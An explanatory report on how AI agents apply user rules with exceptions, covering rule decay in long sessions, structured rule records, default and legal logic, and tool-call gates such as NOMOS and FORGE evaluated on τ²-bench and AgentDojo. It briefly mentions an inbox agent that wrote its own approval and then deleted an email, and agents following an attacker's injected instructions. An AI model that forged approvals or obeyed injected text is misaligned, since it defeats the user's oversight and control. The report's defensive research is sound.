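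Customer-service policies often contain rules with several alternative exceptions, such as "no refunds unless the item arrived broken or the shop sent the wrong one." Qi and colleagues do not score these rules separately from simpler conditions, so their results do not include an error rate for rules built like the email rule.

### Rules that lose influence in a long session

A model may follow a rule at the start of a session and stop following it later, even though the rule is still in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* tests this with an uncompacted conversation of about 100,000 tokens. The first user message contains a rule, and a later question has two possible answers, only one of which obeys it.

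With the rule at the start of the history, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 46% to 51% without any rule. Two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, improved by less than two percentage points. When the rule instead came after a compacted history, immediately before the question, gpt-oss-120b complied 94% to nearly 100% of the time, and the smaller models exceeded 99%. The rule was then both closer to the question and in a much shorter text, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

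Only one of the 15 rules in that test required the user's approval before an action. Another prohibited the agent from asking for confirmation, which resembles the landlord exception. An agent that broke that rule would ask an unnecessary question, so the overall rates combine cases where the agent was less cautious than the rules require with cases where it was more cautious.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared prohibitions with requirements. An agent read eight formatting rules at the second turn of a software debugging session and had to write a report on the fault several turns later. Five rules were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points, and three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, well within the models'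 context windows.

The table gives the share of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points, for the four models with results for each rule.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral and Qwen included the incident number in every report at every turn, so a user who checked only for the number would have thought the agent was still following its instructions.

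There is little evidence for Gamage's general conclusion that compliance with prohibitions falls while compliance with requirements holds steady. Most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions was still 87% or higher at turn 25. Compliance with one requirement was also poor, as Qwen ended its reports with a compulsory tag less than half the time, even at turn 5.

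The incident number may have persisted because it appeared in each of the agent's earlier responses, which gave the model examples to copy. Obeying a ban provides no such examples, and a violation may encourage further violations, so a bullet list at turn 10 may lead to another at turn 16. Gamage acknowledges both possibilities but did not separate them from the effect of distance.

None of the eight rules had an exception. If the email rule's ban faded in the same way, the rule would loosen and the agent would send emails without approval. The landlord sentence gives permission, rather than prohibiting or requiring something. If that permission faded while the ban remained, the agent would ask before reporting a dripping tap.

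A user could also write the limit as a requirement: "Before sending an email outside the company, show me the draft and wait for my approval." In a session with many outside emails, the agent's earlier requests for approval would serve as examples. The new wording might not help if the session has only one outside email, because the agent would have no earlier request to copy.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before they fade, at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, but does not report testing this. *Lost in Context Compaction* gives the idea some support, because compliance was high when the rule came immediately before the question. For the email rule, the software could insert both sentences each time the agent is about to send something, instead of once after each compaction. The inbox agent received its reminder only once, at the start of a stretch that could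 last hundreds of turns, so distance from the reminder may explain some of the 13 failures.

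## How is a rule with exceptions written as a structured record?

A condition-action record stores a rule in fixed fields, such as action, object, condition and exception. A model that reads the email rule as text has to work out before every email that the second sentence overrides the first. With a record, somebody works this out once, when the rule is stored, and gives each exception its own field. Software can then detect an empty field much more easily than it could detect a clause missing from a paragraph.

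Santos-Grueiro proposes records with six fields: subject, action, object, effect, condition and evidence. These records have no separate field for exceptions, so an exception has to go in the condition field. The version below gives exceptions their own field and adds fields for the duration and the user's original words.

| Field | Entry for the email rule | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
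| Actor | The user's email assistant | Does the rule also bind other agents that the assistant starts? |
| Action | Send an email | Do calendar invitations and automatic forwarding count? |
| Object | A message with any recipient outside the company's domain | Is a contractor with a company address inside or outside? |
| Effect | Forbid | Should the agent discard a forbidden email, or hold it and ask? |
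| Condition | None, as the ban is the default | Does the ban cover the user's personal account? |
| Exception 1 | The user has approved the draft | Does approval survive an edit? |
| Evidence for exception 1 | A logged approval, tied to one text and its recipients | Does "looks good" count as approval? |
| Exception 2 | The email goes to the landlord and is about repairs | What if it also mentions the rent? |
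| Evidence for exception 2 | A matching address, and a judgement about the subject | Who makes that judgement? |
| Duration | Until the user changes the rule | Does one approval allow one sending or several? |
| Original words | Both sentences, exactly as the user typed them | Nothing |

The user's two sentences leave most of the questions in the last column unanswered, including the one about edits. Suppose the user approves an offer to a supplier, and the agent then corrects a spelling mistake. If the record ties the approval to the draft's identifier, the approval still applies after the correction. But it would also apply after a change to the price, because the identifier stays the same, and that would loosen the rule. If the record instead ties the approval to the exact text and recipients, the agent has to ask again even after moving a comma. Software can easily enforce this stricter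 version by storing a hash of the approved email, a short code that changes whenever the text does.

A person would probably settle such questions as they came up, but whoever fills in a record has to answer them in advance. If a model fills in the fields, it may choose an answer without telling the user. Keeping the original words lets the user check the entries later. It also preserves terms such as "about repairs" that no field can make exact.

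The software can also use the action and object fields to select which records to load. Before the model acts, the recipient of an email is unknown, so Santos-Grueiro recommends loading every rule that could apply to the actions available for the request. Once the model has proposed an email, the software can select exactly the rules that cover it.

### Defaults and exceptions

Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly, as Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* shows with the example of birds. "All birds fly" contradicts "penguins are birds that don't fly". Writing the exceptions into the first statement removes the contradiction, but then nobody can conclude that a bird called Tweety flies without first proving that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception. With a default rule, we can conclude that Tweety flies unless the known facts prove that she is an exception.

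Reiter (1980), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave this kind of reasoning a formal system. A default rule in it has three parts, which *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* lists as a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. The consequent follows if the prerequisite is known and nothing known contradicts the justifications. For an email *e*, the running rule becomes:

outside(*e*) : not approved(*e*), not landlord-repair(*e*) / forbidden(*e*)

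The rule forbids emails to anyone outside the company unless the known facts show that the user has approved the email or that it is a repair email to the landlord.

New facts can overturn a conclusion that rests on a default. In an example from Reiter, a travel program plans a customer's whole trip on the assumption that it will start from Palo Alto, then learns that the customer is in Los Angeles. The program now has to redo only some legs of the trip. Reiter's solution is to store each conclusion with the assumptions that support it. An email agent could need the same information. If it has scheduled three repair emails and then learns that the landlord has sold the flat, it has to find every email that relied on the landlord exception.

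Defaults can also conflict. Reiter gives a pair of rules where one concludes B if nobody can prove A, and the other concludes A if nobody can prove B. The answer depends on which rule runs first. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, settles such conflicts by preferring the more specific rule. This works for the running example, because repair emails to the landlord are one kind of outside email, so the permission for them overrides the general ban.

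### Exceptions to exceptions

Laws often limit their own exceptions, and programmers have been translating laws into code since the 1980s. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an early attempt, in which a student translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months. A version with some 150 rules ran on a small computer.

Section 11 of the Act has a nested exception. Subsection (1) makes certain people British citizens. Subsection (2) excludes some of them "unless" they meet a further condition. Sergot and colleagues wrote subsection (2) as a test called "prevented by 11.2", which is true of a person if the exclusion applies to them and they do not meet the further condition. They then added "and not prevented by 11.2" to the rule for subsection (1). The program therefore has to check the exception, including the further condition,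 before it can apply the main rule.

Suppose the user adds a limit to the landlord sentence: "Emails to our landlord about repairs are fine without asking, unless they agree to a cost." The same construction gives three statements:

- An outside email is forbidden unless it is permitted.
- It is permitted if the user has approved the draft.
- It is permitted if it goes to the landlord, is about repairs and does not agree to a cost.

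If *C* is the set of emails that agree to a cost, the rule now permits *A* ∪ (*L* \ *C*), which is approved drafts plus the landlord repair emails that don't agree to a cost. An email accepting a £200 repair bill therefore needs the user's approval before the agent can send it.

For that last case, the record has to state explicitly that approval ranks above the limit on costs, because the new clause in the user's sentence limits only what the agent may do "without asking". Preferring the more specific rule would not settle the case, because approved emails and emails that agree to a cost overlap, but neither group contains the other.

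*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language of the same name that lets programmers state such an order, using a version of Reiter's logic in which some defaults take priority over others. A programmer can write the general case in one place and its exceptions in another, as legislators do. According to *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, the official text of the law sits beside the code so that lawyers can check the translation, much as the last field of the email record keeps the user's sentences. If two exceptions conflict, or no case covers the facts, the program stops with an error. An email agent could likewise stop and ask the user when two exceptions of equal rank conflict.

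### What "unless" should not allow a program to infer

Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, discusses another part of the Act, which bars the Secretary of State from depriving a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it would not be good for the public for that person to remain a citizen. A programmer might translate this as "if the Secretary of State deprives someone of citizenship, the Secretary of State is satisfied". The two are equivalent in ordinary logic. But a program that uses the translation to draw conclusions will infer from any deprivation that the Secretary of State must have been satisfied, so the rule no longer limits what the Secretary of State can do.

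The email rule has the same weakness. A plausible translation of the first sentence, "If the agent sends an outside email, the user has approved it", would let a program infer approval from an email the agent had already sent. Kowalski treats such rules as constraints instead. The program must never allow a state in which the agent has sent an email the user hasn't approved. If a proposed action would create that state, the program withholds the action and doesn't change the facts about approval.

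The evidence field should name a source that the agent cannot write to, such as a button that only the user can press. In the inbox experiment, an agent wrote its own approval, and a record that accepted any approving sentence in the conversation would not have stopped it.

### When nobody knows whether the exception holds

Logic programs often treat a statement as false if they can't prove it. This is called negation as failure, and it depends on the closed-world assumption that the program knows every relevant fact. In Reiter's example, a traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an airline's timetable can conclude that the airline doesn't run one, but only because the timetable is complete. A log of approvals works the same way if it records all of them. If the user sometimes approves drafts by phone, a missing entry is only weak evidence that a draft wasn't approved.

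Sergot and colleagues found negation as failure suitable for most of the exceptions in the Act. When a rule limits what an agent may do, the safety of using negation as failure depends on what the exception does.

| Unknown fact | If the fact is true | Result of treating "unknown" as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user approved this draft? | The ban lifts | The agent asks, perhaps unnecessarily |
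| Is this address the landlord's? | The ban may lift | The agent asks, perhaps unnecessarily |
| Does this email agree to a cost? | The ban returns | The agent may send a forbidden email |

The situation in the last row could arise if the agent writes "please go ahead with the plumber" without knowing who will pay. Treating the unknown fact as false removes the limit on the landlord exception. To be safe in all three cases, the agent should require proof that an exception to a ban applies and that a limit on that exception does not.

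Some laws presume a fact until it is disproved. Under the Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the child should be a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found that a simple program concluded the opposite. Because it could not show that either parent qualified, it inferred that neither did and treated this as showing the contrary. They fixed this by requiring that both parents be identified and found not to qualify, and by having the program ask its user for facts it could not derive.

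A record therefore needs three possible values for each exception (yes, no and unknown) and an instruction for what to do when the value is unknown. Some legal programming languages already allow for this. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, PROLEG, which gives a conclusion a default value when there is no evidence, so that it can represent which side in a dispute has to prove a point. For the email rule, the burden of proof should fall on the agent, and the instruction for "unknown" is to ask the user.

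### Records in an in-car assistant

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, use a language model to write such records. Their system is a harness, software that surrounds a model and checks its work, for an assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. At the start of a conversation, a model converts the written policy into rules. Each rule has an identifier, the tools that trigger it, a requirement and one of seven types: precondition, automatic action, confirmation, prohibition, disclosure, constraint or selection.

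A second pass converts some of these rules into a form that software can execute. One rule in the policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close any window open more than 20%.

| Part of the executable rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool that supplies the facts | Read the window positions |
| Value to check | The position of each window |
| Comparison | Greater than |
| Threshold | 20 |
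| Required action | Close that window |

Suppose the driver's window is open 25%, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the harness rejects the draft and supplies the two missing commands, one for each front window. The harness simulates the effects of a draft before checking it, so if the assistant also proposed to open every window to 50%, the harness would require it to close all four.

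When a fact is missing, the harness waits for it. For example, it holds the air-conditioning command until the assistant has read the window positions. For actions that need consent, it searches the conversation for a question from the assistant and a "yes" from the user. But the harness can still let errors through. If a check crashes, it reports no problem, because the developers did not want a faulty check to block a good draft. After a limited number of revisions, the harness gives the model one last chance to correct any remaining errors and then releases the result without checking it again.

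Bouchekir and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. The assistant attempted each task three times.

| Measure | Harness | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Success rate of a single attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tokens per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |
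| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The first row matters most for an assistant that has to obey a policy every time, and the gain there is a single task out of 30. The harness ranked between ninth and eleventh of 21 entries on that measure. It used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took six times as long. The comparison covers the whole harness, including 25 other checks and a second model that reviews doubtful findings, so it doesn't show how much the rule records contributed.

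The harness did best on tasks that tested whether the assistant made things up, where 90% of single attempts succeeded, and worst on ambiguous requests, where 50% did. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask. An exception often determines whether the assistant needs to ask. A record of the landlord exception could mark the question as unnecessary, provided that something has already established that the email is about repairs.

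### How splitting a rule detaches its exception

The harness produces its typed rules by splitting compound clauses into rules with one condition and one remedy each. Short rules are easier to check. Splitting the air-conditioning rule loses nothing, but splitting the email rule could make it stricter or looser.

| Separate rules after splitting | Effect on the email rule |
|---|---|
| "Block outside emails." "Allow approved drafts." "Allow repair emails to the landlord." | Tightened, if the software enforces each rule separately: the first blocks everything |
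| "Block unapproved outside emails." "Allow emails to the landlord." "Allow emails about repairs." | Loosened, if permissions override the ban: the agent may write to the landlord about rent, or to a plumber |

In the first row, the exceptions are still stored but no longer connected to the ban. In the second, splitting the landlord exception has changed "and" to "or".

The in-car harness would be prone to the first error. It collects the actions required by every active rule, then removes those the assistant has already performed or included in its draft. One rule cannot cancel another's requirement in this calculation, and none of the seven types is a permission. A landlord exception stored as its own rule would therefore have no effect on the ban. The reported results do not separate rules with exceptions from other rules, so they do not show how often this happens.

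It is possible to split the email rule correctly, but the exceptions have to go with every part. The ban applies to an outside email that has no approval and is not both to the landlord and about repairs. An email fails to be both if it fails to be either one, which gives two rules:

- Block an outside email if the user has not approved it and it does not go to the landlord.
- Block an outside email if the user has not approved it and it is not about repairs.

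Together these block exactly the same emails as the original. But each still has three conditions, and an executable rule in the harness has room for only one comparison. Kowalski describes a similar method, in which the programmer replaces a separate exception by adding its condition to every rule it limits. The result is easy for a computer to run but less like the original text, and if the programmer misses one of the affected rules, that rule will lack the exception.

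### What happened when facts became separate records

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, compared summaries with discrete records, which they call Knowledge Objects. Each has a subject, a predicate (the relation or property), an object and a source. For example, "we decided against Redis" (a database program) becomes "caching technology, vetoed, Redis", with the date of the meeting. The records sit in a database outside the conversation, and software finds them by subject and predicate.

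In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed 2,000 invented facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Given only the summary, it answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. With the records, it answered all 20 correctly.

A second test is closer to the problem of stored instructions. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project constraints through an 88-turn conversation, stating each once. The constraints included a client's veto on Redis and a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The researchers then repeatedly compacted the conversation.

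| Rounds of compaction | Constraints kept in the summary | Constraints kept as records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 100% |
| 3 | 46% | 100% |

The figures for summaries are averages over five runs. Their exact size is somewhat uncertain because the paper's results for facts are not very consistent. In a comparison of four models, Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions correctly after fivefold compression, but in the first test it answered 40% correctly after much heavier compression. Still, all four models lost most of the facts at high compression.

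The 100% for records is expected, since the database was never compressed. It shows that a record comes back intact when something looks it up, not that an agent complies with the rule. An agent may never look up the record, as with a conversation saved to a file, and Zahn and Chana describe constraints as the information people are least likely to ask about again. The trigger tools in the in-car harness avoid this problem because a proposed action brings up the rule automatically.

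Looking up a record can also fail. When the researchers phrased questions in unusual ways, accuracy fell to 80% because the predicate in the question no longer matched the one in the database. A failed search for a drug fact leaves the question unanswered, but if the record is a rule, software could mistake the failed search for permission, so it should ask the user instead.

A Knowledge Object has no field for exceptions. The email ban could be stored as "outside email, requires, approval", but the landlord exception would need a second object with a different predicate, and a search for the first would not return the second. Zahn and Chana tested questions that required two records. The system answered 15 of 19 correctly and got the rest wrong because it failed to identify both searches it needed. An agent that made this mistake with the email rule could find the ban and miss the landlord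 exception. A single record containing the ban and both exceptions would need only one search.

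## How is a written rule turned into code that blocks an action?

Software has to check the ban on outside emails and its two exceptions whenever the agent tries to send an email, because a record that stores the rule can't block anything. Developers call this software a tool-call gate. It receives each tool call the model proposes and checks the call before it runs, so it can still block a forbidden email if the model has misread the rule or lost it in compaction.

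Turning the user's two sentences into a working gate takes five steps.

1. Extract the elements. A person or a language model picks out the action, the object, the conditions and the exceptions.
2. Write the policy code. A model or a compiler turns those elements into statements that software can evaluate.
3. Check the code. Tests, automatic analysis or a mathematical proof look for mistakes before anyone relies on it.
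4. Connect the gate. Every call to the email tool goes through it, along with the facts it needs.
5. Decide. For each call, the gate allows the action, blocks it, or holds it and asks the user.

### The email rule as code

In short pseudocode, with a note beside each fact, the rule looks like this:

```
when the agent calls send_email(recipients, subject, body):

    outside = recipients with no company address      # readable
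    if outside is empty:
        ALLOW

    if the approval log contains
       hash(recipients, subject, body):               # readable
        ALLOW

    if outside contains only the landlord's address   # readable
       and the email is about repairs:                # NOT readable
        ALLOW

    otherwise HOLD the email and ASK the user
```

The code lists the exceptions to the ban and requests confirmation for any other action. As in a summary, leaving out a whole exception makes the rule stricter, while leaving out only the "about repairs" condition makes it looser.

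The gate reads the recipients from the call. It can check the approval log if the user approves drafts by pressing a button that stores a hash of the exact text and recipients. It can identify the landlord once somebody has saved the landlord's email address. But no field records whether an email is about repairs, because that depends on what the text means.

The gate can handle that line in several ways, all with drawbacks. It can treat the answer as unknown and ask about every email to the landlord, but then the second sentence of the rule has no effect. It can search for the word "repair", but this would miss the dripping tap and let through a request for lower rent until the repairs are finished. It can also ask a language model, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that code avoids.

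### Who translates, who checks, what enforces

Several research teams have automated some or all of these steps. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler, also called NOMOS, that turns a company's written policy into rules for a gate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) generate a separate guard program for each tool. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, translate access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate for customer-service agents that combines code with a model's answers to fixed questions.

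| System | What translates the rule | What checks the translation | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A language model, limited to a fixed list of conditions | Automatic checks of each rule, then a replay of recorded sessions | Code |
| FORGE | A language model, or a person writing Datalog directly | Human review, plus coverage and entailment checks | Code that also examines what led to the action |
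| Per-tool guards | A language model | Tests, with failed guards generated again | Code |
| Prose2Policy | A language model | A style checker, a compiler and generated tests | Open Policy Agent |
| JevAct | A language model | One round of repairs using logged calls | Code and a second model |

All of these systems use a language model to translate written rules into code, so the model could drop an exception from the code, as it might from a summary. But the translation happens once, in advance, and produces a fixed text that people and software can inspect.

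In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) turn rules from documents such as the EU AI Act and the US health privacy rule into records with separate fields for conditions, exceptions and evidence. They scored GPT-5-mini's entries for similarity to human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Exceptions scored 0.91 and conditions 0.44. The score for exceptions may be high partly because some clauses have none, and both versions leave the field empty.

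NOMOS restricts the model more tightly, letting it write only "block when" followed by a condition from a prepared list. The compiler then works out whether the result is a ban or a requirement. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were reversed, so they blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues also run the extraction five times and keep only the rules that appear in most of the runs. However, a person must prepare the list of conditions and the code to evaluate each one. The email rule would need a condition for "about repairs", and nobody can write code that evaluates it reliably.

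### Why a list of questions is not enough

JevAct's translator starts by writing yes-or-no questions about each tool that changes data. For an airline's customer-service policy, it wrote 86 questions, including whether the user asked to cancel the reservation and whether any of the reservation's flights had already left. The simplest gate would require an acceptable answer to every question.

A list of separate questions that must all pass can't express the airline's cancellation rule. A customer may cancel if any one of four conditions holds: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. If all four had to hold, the gate would block an economy passenger who booked this morning from cancelling. *Think Before You Act* therefore adds a second step, in which the translator joins the questions with "and",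 "or" and "not".

The email rule has the same structure. A checklist would ask whether the user approved the draft, whether it goes to the landlord and whether it is about repairs, and would then demand three yeses. The only outside emails it allowed would be approved repair requests to the landlord. The correct formula for an outside email is:

approved or (to the landlord and about repairs)

The translator also wrote a summary question asking whether at least one of the four conditions was met, and JevAct's final formula for cancellations uses that question instead of the conditions themselves. The "or" is therefore part of a question for a model instead of part of the code. A separate Python function can still check parts of the answer that appear in the booking records, such as the hours since booking.

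NOMOS inverts the same airline rule so that it forbids cancellation when none of the listed grounds holds, and code evaluates the whole condition.

JevAct's translation prompt also covers exceptions that nobody has mentioned. In phone support, one troubleshooting step is to turn on roaming if the customer is travelling. An early translation counted this step as settled if roaming was on "or the user is not traveling", so the exception seemed to apply when nobody had asked about travel. Under the current prompt, a condition is not ruled out just because nobody has discussed it, so the checklist now includes a step for the agent to ask about it.

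### Rules that compile but do not work

A rule can be valid code and still block the actions needed to satisfy it. One policy that Yu and colleagues compiled required a shop's agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued past that step. The email rule could fail in the same way if the agent asked for approval by writing to the user's private address, because that message would itself be an outside email that needs approval.

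The compiler checks for such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, without running a model. It found structural defects in 37% of the extracted airline rules and 13% of the retail ones, and it repaired or rejected those rules. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

Some defects leave a gate in place but keep it from blocking anything. In one set of office tasks, the email tool stored addressees in a field called "recipients", but the rule's condition checked a field called "recipient". Because the check found no addressees, it let every email through. Five of the set's six connections between rules and tools had this fault, and the gate stopped almost no attacks. The code loaded without errors, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

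A rule can pass structural checks and still make no sense. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but NOMOS produced a rule that blocked the request when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded sessions that had ended successfully. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those sessions.

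Prose2Policy relies on tests instead. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran it on 485 access rules from a public dataset. It accepted 389 as clear enough, and 371 of those produced code that compiled. The tool then generated tests for each policy. In these tests, the code refused 98.9% of forbidden requests but allowed only 82.2% of permitted ones.

The generated code denies everything by default, so a version of the email rule that had lost both exceptions would still pass every test that expects a refusal. Only tests that expect an approved draft or a repair request to go through would reveal the loss. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures in those tests to the test generator, which struggles with nested conditions, and not to the policies.

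The generated tests can also share the code's errors, because both come from the same extracted elements. If the extraction drops "about repairs", the code will allow any email to the landlord and no test will fail. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk and plan to generate tests separately. Similarly, a mathematical proof can show that code meets a formal specification, but somebody still has to write "about repairs" into the specification.

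### Where the gate gets its facts

The gate also must not rely on the agent's own claims. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user has written, so it ignores an agent that writes "the user has approved this". This would have stopped the inbox agent that wrote its own approval and then deleted an email.

What happens when a fact is missing depends on how the compiler words the rule. A rule worded "block until the user has confirmed" blocks the action if the confirmation is missing. With "block while the recipient is unknown", the action may go through if the gate has no information about the recipient. Yu and colleagues therefore word approval rules in the "until" form.

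NOMOS also allows only one attempt per confirmation, even if that attempt fails. In one session, the user confirmed a flight booking, which failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt, and the agent passed the user to a human. An email gate built like this would require the user to approve the same draft again whenever the mail server failed. That is safe, but few users would expect it from the words "unless I've approved the draft".

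FORGE keeps a wider record, a graph of messages, tool calls and results that shows which earlier events may have influenced each action. A rule can then block an email to an outside recipient if its text depends on both a confidential file and a document from a stranger, even if neither is suspicious alone. For the email rule, the graph could help show that an approval came before a particular email was sent and that it concerned that draft.

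### How well the gates worked

Most of the results come from two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. In AgentDojo, an agent does office or banking tasks while reading text that contains an attacker's instructions.

| Test | Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline service | Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
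| NOMOS, airline service | Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail service | Changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| NOMOS, retail service | Tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| NOMOS, banking | Attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| NOMOS, banking with no attack | Tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| FORGE, six airline and retail tasks | Trials passed | 58% | 98% |
| JevAct, airline service with GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed | 52.0% | 65.3% |

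These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the agents and tasks differed. The FORGE result that Yu and colleagues report covers six selected tasks, while NOMOS was tested on all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail ones, with a fairly small open-weight model as the agent. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE was about as secure as a stricter method that tracks the flow of information, and that the agent completed considerably more of the user's tasks with FORGE.

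The airline agent under NOMOS broke the policy less often partly because it made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. The gate refused another 226 attempts. The agent still completed at least as many tasks, since a forbidden change usually ruins an airline task. In both the airline and retail tests, the differences in tasks completed are too small to be certain, but the airline agent's success over repeated attempts clearly improved.

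The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before an action. Yu and colleagues counted a violation whenever one "yes" covered two changes. If a single "yes" may cover a whole list, the airline violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. Similarly, when a user approves "the drafts" for five customers, it is unclear whether that one approval counts for all five.

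Most of the violations that got through the retail gate came from missing code. Of the 40 violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. Another 14 broke the confirmation rule, mostly because the compiler had not connected it to the tool that changes a customer's address. If the compiler misses a clause or doesn't connect a rule to a tool, the gate lets the resulting violations through without warning.

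JevAct's results varied more. On the airline tasks, the rate of success in all three attempts rose for four of the six agent models and fell for two. In a single trial with GPT-4.1, the code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, the model's questions alone to 57%, and both together to 72%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from facts that code can read. In a separate test on labelled calls, the questions caught 32 of 101 incorrect changes and wrongly flagged 2 of 159 correct ones.

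The code raised more false alarms at first, flagging 11.3% of correct changes. The translator then reviewed examples of what the code had flagged and fixed bugs such as reading an error message as a customer record, which cut the rate to 1.4%. JevAct also drops any question that flags too many changes, as it did with 17 of the 86 airline questions. A dropped question counts as a yes in the formula, so reducing false alarms this way can leave a condition that the model no longer checks.

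### Exceptions that the code loses

Under the airline policy in τ²-bench, customers can't modify basic economy flights, but they can change to a different cabin on the same flights. One tool makes both kinds of change. NOMOS attached the ban to that tool, so the gate also refused cabin changes. In a sample that Yu and colleagues reviewed, all 15 refusals under this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin. They judged four of these refusals to be false alarms. In the other 11, a reviewing model flagged something else, such as the price or payment method.

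Yu and colleagues measured violations with hand-written rules that contained the same mistake. When they compared the gate's refusals on recorded airline sessions with those rules, the two agreed in all 228 cases. An independent check can't reveal a missing exception if the check omits it too.

Repairing a rule can also remove an exception. When NOMOS finds a rule that checks a field the tool doesn't have, it can substitute a broader condition that does match. The original condition allowed recipients already in the user's transaction history, but the substitute does not exempt them. For agents working in a messaging app, this repair cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 14%. Many of those tasks involved a channel or link that the user had never named and the agent had found by reading.

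In FORGE, as in the in-car assistant, an exception stored as its own rule has no effect on the ban, because a denial overrides a permission. A translator might still turn each of the user's sentences into its own rule:

```
Deny(e)  :- OutsideEmail(e), not Approved(e).
Allow(e) :- LandlordRepair(e).
```

This reads like the original, but it blocks every unapproved repair email. The exception has to go inside the ban:

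```
Deny(e)  :- OutsideEmail(e), not Approved(e), not LandlordRepair(e).
```

Sometimes the engine has no way to express the condition. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated 714 sentences from requirements documents for a health-record system, a university's course registration and a conference. Their records had a place for conditions, as in a rule that lets students register until registration closes. They lost few conditions at this stage. Errors appeared in 31 sentences, and only four of those errors were dropped conditions.

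Habib and colleagues then exported the rules to the Policy Machine, an access-control engine from the US standards institute NIST. The engine can't check conditions, so the export kept them as comments, which the engine ignores. As a result, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) applied at all times. A student could have registered after the deadline, even though the file still listed it.

Habib and colleagues also made a strict export, which leaves conditional permissions out of the engine. The engine therefore denies requests that depend on them. A separate list gives each omitted permission with its condition and source sentence, so that the application can check the condition. Of 390 test requests, the strict export denied 23 that the first export had granted and changed no other answer. They recommend the strict export for real use.

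Both exports keep conditional bans and apply them at all times, which can only make a policy stricter. In the email rule, the first export would turn "Emails to our landlord about repairs are fine" into permission to send the landlord anything, while the strict export would drop it from the policy and put it in the list. If the translator stored "Don't email anyone outside the company unless I've approved the draft" as a conditional ban, either export would forbid approved drafts too. The ban would also override the landlord permission, because bans take precedence in this engine. No email could go outside the company until the application handled the exceptions itself.

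### What the gate guarantees

A gate can guarantee that the agent never takes an action the code forbids, however the model behaves. According to Palumbo and colleagues, this guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate before it takes effect and the facts the gate receives are true. If the agent can also send email through a web browser, a gate on the email tool will not check those emails. If the stored address for the landlord is wrong, the gate will apply the exception to a stranger.

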